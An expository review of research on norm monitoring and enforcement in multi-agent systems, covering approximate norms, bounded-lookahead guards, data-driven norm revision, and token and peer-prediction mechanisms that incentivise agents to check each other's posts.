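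Criado and Such object that operators cannot rewrite laws and contracts. This objection is serious if the approximation is supposed to replace the original, but less serious if the approximation only determines what the monitor reports. The legal limit can stay at 60 while the camera reports only drivers at 80, and each report is valid under the law. However, an operator required to enforce the limit in full can't do so this way. Criado and Such's methods leave the law unchanged and may detect more violations, but choosing which cars to watch still wouldn't let this camera tell 60 from 70.

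The 2014 paper gives two other reasons for working out the approximate norm, which apply even if no law is rewritten. Designers need to know whether the norms they can enforce would bring the system close enough to the behaviour they want. Agents that take norms into account need to know which norms are actually enforced to decide rationally whether to comply.

Telling the agents which norm is enforced may increase the number of missed violations. A driver who learns that the camera reports only speeds above 70 loses one reason to stay at 60. The 2014 analysis compares norms on given sets of paths and does not model how agents respond to the norms.

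### Preventing violations with limited foresight

A system that blocks forbidden behaviour in advance is limited instead by how far ahead it can look. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) study this case in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*. They assume that the system observes the past perfectly and has a complete model of what the agents can do. A *guard* takes the history so far and returns the permitted next states. Ideally, it prevents every violation, allows all lawful behaviour, and always permits at least one next state.

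Suppose the system must choose between two branches, one that unavoidably leads to a forbidden state after three steps and one that is always safe. A guard that looks three steps ahead blocks the dangerous branch. A guard that looks only two steps ahead allows the first step onto that branch, but must then block every next step because they all lead to the forbidden state.

For a norm of the form "*p* must always hold", a lookahead as long as the number of states in the system is always enough, because a run that stays safe forever must eventually repeat a state. If the designer computes in advance which states make a violation unavoidable, a lookahead of one step is enough, because the guard only has to check whether the next state is one of them.

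Norms that require something to happen eventually, without a deadline, are harder to enforce. An agent can postpone the required action without breaking the norm, as long as it doesn't postpone forever. A guard can enforce such a norm only by forcing the action within a limited time, which blocks agents that would have complied later. The enforceable norm is therefore stricter than the original, the reverse of the 2014 approximation.

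### Revising a norm from data

The 2014 construction needs a theory that links what the monitor can query to what the norm mentions, and sometimes nobody has one. For example, a road authority may want to limit emissions and travel times but be able to state norms only about speed and distance. Alechina, Dastani and Logan later worked with Davide Dell'Anna and others on using data instead. An evaluator labels each recorded path as good or bad for the system's objective, and the task is to find a conditional norm that the bad paths violate and the good ones obey.

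Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* that deciding whether such a norm exists is NP-complete. The problem is therefore NP-hard, like choosing the best sensors within a budget, although a proposed norm is quick to check. Finding a norm within a given distance of an existing one is also NP-complete. Limiting the distance keeps the change small for people who have accepted the old norm. In some cases no solution exists. For example, if a bad path differs from a good one only by repeating a state, no conditional norm can separate them, for the same reason that conditional norms can't forbid braking in two consecutive states.

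*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a heuristic for prohibitions. It generates candidate revisions from the recorded states and selects the one with the highest accuracy, the share of paths classified correctly. To weaken a prohibition, the method makes the condition and the forbidden statement more specific and the deadline less specific, as in (*c*−, P(*φ*−), *d*+). It can also strengthen a norm by reversing all three changes, or alter it by mixing them. But accuracy counts forbidding a good path and allowing a bad one as equally serious errors, so the method lacks the 2014 guarantee against unfair punishment. Dell'Anna and colleagues note that a designer can substitute another measure if one error is more serious than the other.

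*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Abstract)*, by Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, describes 100 simulations of a highway, each with a randomly generated norm and 1,500 vehicles. A quarter of the drivers ignored the norm. A journey counted as good if the vehicle emitted less than 100 grams of CO₂ per second and covered the 10 km in under 450 seconds. The original norms classified 54% of journeys correctly on average. Weakening the norms raised this only to 56%, because most were already too weak. Strengthening them raised it to 75%, and altering them raised it to 78%.

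The full paper also tests altered norms on journeys the method had not used. On journeys held back from the same simulations, average accuracy rose from 53% to 78%. On new traffic with no norm in force, it rose only from 50% to 59%. The smaller gain is probably the better guide for an operator, because drivers may behave differently once the norm changes, in which case the old recordings would no longer represent the traffic.

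## Who will do the monitoring when it is costly, and can all violations be caught?

The monitors discussed so far were imperfect because they could not observe some of the facts. Monitoring can also fail because it takes effort and nobody wants to do it. Suppose a website lets agents post content but forbids abusive comments and copyrighted images. Anyone who examines a post can tell whether it breaks the rules, but the operator of a large site may not be able to afford to examine them all. In *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), Alechina, Halpern, Ian Kash and Brian Logan propose a way to get the agents to check each other's posts. The four had circulated an earlier version as *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016).

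The mechanism rewards checkers with tokens instead of paying them out of fines, because in an open system an agent that owes a fine can leave and come back under another identity. Tokens are worth nothing in themselves, but an agent needs one every time it posts. New agents start with none, so nobody gains by leaving and rejoining.

### How the tokens work

In each round, the system picks an agent at random to post something. A post that appears on the site is worth 1 to its author, and checking a post costs the checker *α*, which is between 0 and 1. A share *b* of posts is bad, meaning that they violate the norm. In the simpler version of the model, their authors don't realise this. Each round goes as follows:

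1. The author pays one token to a randomly chosen agent. An author without a token cannot post.
2. Every other agent that holds fewer than *k* tokens volunteers to check the post, and the system picks one of them at random.
3. If the post is good, it appears on the site and the checker earns nothing.
4. If the post is bad, the system discards it, and a randomly chosen agent with at least 1/*b* tokens pays the checker 1/*b* tokens.

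A checker finds a bad post with probability *b*, so a reward of 1/*b* tokens averages one token per check, which is what a post costs. If one post in five is bad, the reward is five tokens.

The agents pay each other, so the total number of tokens never changes. If a central bank instead collected a token for every post and paid the rewards, any reward other than 1/*b* would gradually leave the agents with too few tokens or too many. Even with the right reward, a run of good or bad luck could do the same, because the bank would pay out only when a checker found a violation. With too few tokens, many agents couldn't pay to post, and with too many, nobody would need to check.

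Charging a random agent for somebody else's bad post is less unfair than it looks, because the violations are accidental and every agent is equally likely to commit one. Each agent therefore pays as much on average as it would if offenders paid. If the agent who posted had to cover the reward, it would need 1 + 1/*b* tokens before posting anything, which is six in the example instead of one.

### Accidental violations

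For accidental violations, Alechina and colleagues prove that the mechanism has an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount *ε* by changing its own strategy. For any *ε*, some threshold *k* gives such an equilibrium if there are enough agents and they care enough about the future. In this equilibrium, somebody checks each post, so no bad post appears.

The proof adapts *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (2012), by Kash, Friedman and Halpern, which studies agents that pay each other in tokens for services. If everyone uses the same threshold, the distribution of tokens becomes predictable, and each agent can work out how many others will volunteer. The more competition an agent expects, the more tokens it should keep in reserve. Its best threshold therefore rises with everyone else's, and a fixed-point theorem shows that there is a threshold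 that is best for each agent when all the others use it too.

In another equilibrium, the threshold is zero, nobody checks anything, and every post appears. The authors suggest that the operator publish the intended threshold and ask agents to follow it.

The operator must also decide how many tokens to issue. With more tokens, fewer authors lack one when they need it. But Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, show that if the average number of tokens per person exceeds a critical level, the only remaining equilibrium is a crash, in which nobody works. They give a babysitting co-op as a real example. On the website, a crash would mean that posts appear unchecked. An operator who aims just below the critical level can cause a crash by slightly misjudging the population.

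The theorem applies to "sufficiently large" systems, so Alechina and colleagues ran simulations to find out how large. They gave agents two tokens each on average, with *k* = 5 and *b* = 0.2, and recorded what share of agents held each number of tokens. With 1,000 agents, the Euclidean distance between the observed and predicted shares stayed below 0.005 over a million rounds. With 100 agents, it stayed below 0.05. Even when every agent started with either no tokens or nine, the shares came close to the prediction after about five rounds per agent.

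They also tried taking one token from each of five agents instead of five tokens from one. This spares agents sudden large losses, but it changed the long-run distribution more than they expected, by a distance of 0.152, and left more agents without tokens. The new distribution was just as stable.

The simulated agents all follow the threshold rule, so the simulations don't test whether agents would want to follow it. They may not want to, because the token from a post's author goes to a random agent, whether or not that agent ever checks, and an agent with fewer than 1/*b* tokens never has to pay a checker. In the simulated settings, an agent who follows the rule can afford to post on about 68% of its turns, and one who never checks can post on about 59%, according to a calculation from the printed rules that is not in the paper. Following the rule is therefore worthwhile only if a check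 costs less than about a tenth of the value of a post.

Agents could avoid paying by staying below 1/*b* tokens. According to the proof sketch, sufficiently patient agents would not do this, but the calculation already assumes an agent that cares only about its long-run average. The theorem is supposed to hold for any *α* below 1, but it seems to need either a lower limit on *α* or a payment rule that gives less to agents who don't check.

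### Deliberate violations

Now suppose authors choose whether to submit a good or a bad post, and a bad post that gets through is worth *κ* > 1 to its author. Alechina and colleagues prove that no equilibrium then has perfect enforcement.

There is no equilibrium in which checkers catch every bad post. If they did, a bad post would earn its author nothing while a good one earned 1, so nobody would submit bad posts. Checkers are rewarded only for finding bad posts, so they would have nothing to gain from checking and would stop. An author would then do better by submitting a bad post.

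The operator can get around this by deciding at random, only after a post is submitted, whether to have it checked. If it has posts checked with probability 1 − 1/*κ*, a bad post gets through with probability 1/*κ* and is then worth *κ*. On average it is worth 1, the same as a good post, so authors are indifferent between the two. The operator picks a tolerable rate of attempted violations, *β*\*, and sets the reward at 1/*β*\* tokens. There is then an approximate equilibrium in which authors submit bad posts at that rate.

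If *κ* = 2 and *β*\* = 0.05, checkers examine half the posts, find that one in twenty of these is bad, and earn 20 tokens for each bad one. The other half are published unchecked, so 2.5% of all posts are bad and unchecked.

Indifferent authors have no reason to settle on 5%, so the operator announces that it will track the share *β* of posts that turn out to be bad and, if this strays too far from the target *β*\*, have posts checked with probability 1 − *β*\*/(*βκ*). If *β* rises to 10%, the checking rate rises to 75% and a bad post is worth only 0.5 on average. If *β* falls to 4%, the checking rate falls to 37.5% and a bad post is worth 1.25. The operator has to calculate *β* from checked posts only. If it divided the number of bad posts found by the number of all posts, it would get 2.5% even when 5% of posts were bad, as intended, and the formula would then stop the checks altogether.

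So the operator has to encourage a few violations to give the checkers a reason to keep checking, which Alechina and colleagues call perverse. Lowering *β*\* makes the rewards rarer and larger, but it doesn't reduce the amount of checking, because the checking rate depends only on *κ*. At *β*\* = 0.001, a checker finds one bad post in a thousand, and somebody must hold 1,000 tokens to pay for it. *β*\* can therefore be "arbitrarily small" in the model, but probably not on a site with a few thousand users.

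Monitoring is worthwhile only if a bad post does enough harm to the site. With *κ* = 2 and a checking cost of 0.1, monitoring increases total welfare if this harm exceeds 1.05, by the paper's formula. The formula leaves out the harm from bad posts that still get through, but including it raises the threshold only to about 1.08.

### Weak checks, different agents and collusion

The model assumes that a check always finds the violation. Alechina and colleagues say that the mechanism is easy to adapt if a check succeeds only with probability *ρ*, but they don't work out the details. If violations are accidental, checking each post once would miss a fraction 1 − *ρ* of them. If they are deliberate, the checking rate has to rise to (1 − 1/*κ*)/*ρ* to keep authors indifferent. With *κ* = 2, that is 62.5% for *ρ* = 0.8, and if *ρ* is below a half, even checking every post once is not enough. If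 the agents cannot observe the violation, like the ringway camera that cannot distinguish 70 mph from 60, *ρ* is zero and no reward will help.

The model also assumes that the agents are alike. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2007) proves that token systems still have equilibria when agents have different payoffs, and Alechina and colleagues expect they can extend their own results in the same way. Deliberate violations look harder to handle, because a given checking rate makes agents indifferent for only one value of *κ*. Suppose the operator assumes *κ* = 2 but a sizeable minority of agents have *κ* = 3. Checking half the posts doesn't deter that minority, for whom a bad post is worth 1.5 on average. The operator would eventually react by raising the checking rate to two thirds, which makes the minority indifferent, but 7.5% of posts would then be bad instead of 5%.

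Agents may also collude. An agent checking a bad post by a member of its own coalition can let it through. By the paper's formula, in a coalition of 100 among 1,000 agents, this happens to about 10% of the coalition's checked posts, or about 1% if two checkers must both approve a post. Alechina and her co-authors expect three checkers to be enough in practice.

The mechanism covers only norms that forbid a single action or the state that results from it. Alechina and colleagues leave conditional norms about more complex behaviour, such as protocols with several steps, to future work.

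### When agents disagree about what counts as a violation

A checker who reports a bad post must supply evidence that others can verify with almost no effort, so nobody has to monitor the checkers. False accusations earn nothing, and a checker who doesn't report a violation they found loses the reward. But no such evidence exists when violations are a matter of judgement, such as whether a Wikipedia article is balanced.

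In *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017) replace the single checker with a randomly chosen committee. A post appears only if more than half of the committee find it acceptable. Members are paid using peer prediction, which rewards people according to how their answers compare with other people's when nobody can establish the right answer. The payments, in tokens, are as follows.

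| Member's vote | Committee accepts the post | Committee rejects the post |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | nothing | pays the author 1 |
| Unacceptable | pays the author 1 | receives slightly less than (1 − *b*)/*b* from the author |

If one post in five is bad, the reward in the bottom right cell is just under 4. A member who always votes "acceptable" without looking then loses 0.2 tokens per post on average. Always voting "unacceptable" would break even if the reward were exactly 4, which is why it is slightly lower. A member who looks, votes honestly and rarely makes a mistake earns about 0.8 tokens per post.

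Honest checking is therefore an equilibrium, but not the only one. If everyone else always votes "acceptable", a member can't do better than to vote the same way without reading anything. Alechina and colleagues expect the honest equilibrium to prevail because most members of the community want the norm to work. That is plausible for Wikipedia, but it relies on the goodwill that the payments were supposed to make unnecessary.

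The payments are also a heavy burden on authors, because under this rule the author pays every member who correctly votes to reject. A unanimous committee of ten would cost nearly 40 tokens, and authors must have enough tokens to pay before they can post. The 2018 mechanism avoids this by charging a random agent.

In the paper's example, each member misjudges a post 10% of the time, and a committee of ten accepts about 0.015% of bad posts. Alechina and her coauthors put the rates of accepting bad posts and rejecting good ones both below 0.05%, but they overlook ties. A five-five split counts as a rejection, so the committee rejects about 0.16% of good posts. They also suggest starting with five members and adding five more only if fewer than four agree, which reduces the average committee size to about 5.4. Both versions assume that members' mistakes are independent, but many members are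 likely to make the same mistake on a borderline post.

Larger committees make fewer errors but require more effort. Taking part is irrational if the members' total effort exceeds the value of a post, so a committee of ten works only if each check takes effort worth less than a tenth of that value.

The 2017 mechanism doesn't need anyone to break the norm on purpose. Even authors who try to comply sometimes misjudge their posts, and these mistakes give the committees enough violations to find. The impossibility proof doesn't apply because it assumes that authors can avoid bad posts whenever they want to. Authors prefer to submit posts they believe to be good as long as their judgement is fairly reliable and *κ* is not too large. If they are right 95% of the time and the committee almost never errs, *κ* can be nearly 19. Some violations still get through, and the operator cannot make their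 share arbitrarily small because the cost of checking limits the size of the committee.

### What if agents misjudge the risk of being caught?

The 2018 equilibrium with deliberate violations requires authors to know how often posts are checked. In the example with *κ* = 2, if authors thought the rate was 60% when it was really 50%, none would submit a bad post, and the checkers would earn nothing.

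In *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information*, Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes (2014) study such mistaken beliefs in a system with a central monitor. They call the probability that the monitor detects a violation the *enforcement intensity* of the norm. In their example, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid with a no-parking cell in the middle. Parking there brings a reward of 0.5 if the monitor misses it and a penalty of 1 if the monitor detects it. Eleven agents each learned the best behaviour for a different intensity, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and then all moved to a grid where the intensity was 0.5.

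Agents that had learned at lower intensities received more sanctions than they expected, so they could tell that something was wrong. Agents that had learned at higher intensities didn't park illegally, so they never found out how rarely the monitor would have caught them. Meneguzzi and colleagues say that these agents could have got higher rewards by parking illegally. But with the stated rewards, parking illegally at an intensity of 0.5 loses 0.25 on average, while stopping in any other cell loses only 0.04. Illegal parking is the better choice only when the intensity is below about 0.36, so an exaggerated belief about the intensity would keep an agent from a beneficial violation only in that range.

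Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest that an operator could exploit this by watching new agents closely at first, then less closely once they have learned to comply. This would reduce the cost of monitoring, but only while the agents don't experiment or share what they learn. For example, a driver could hear from others that the camera on a road is usually off, without risking a fine to find out.
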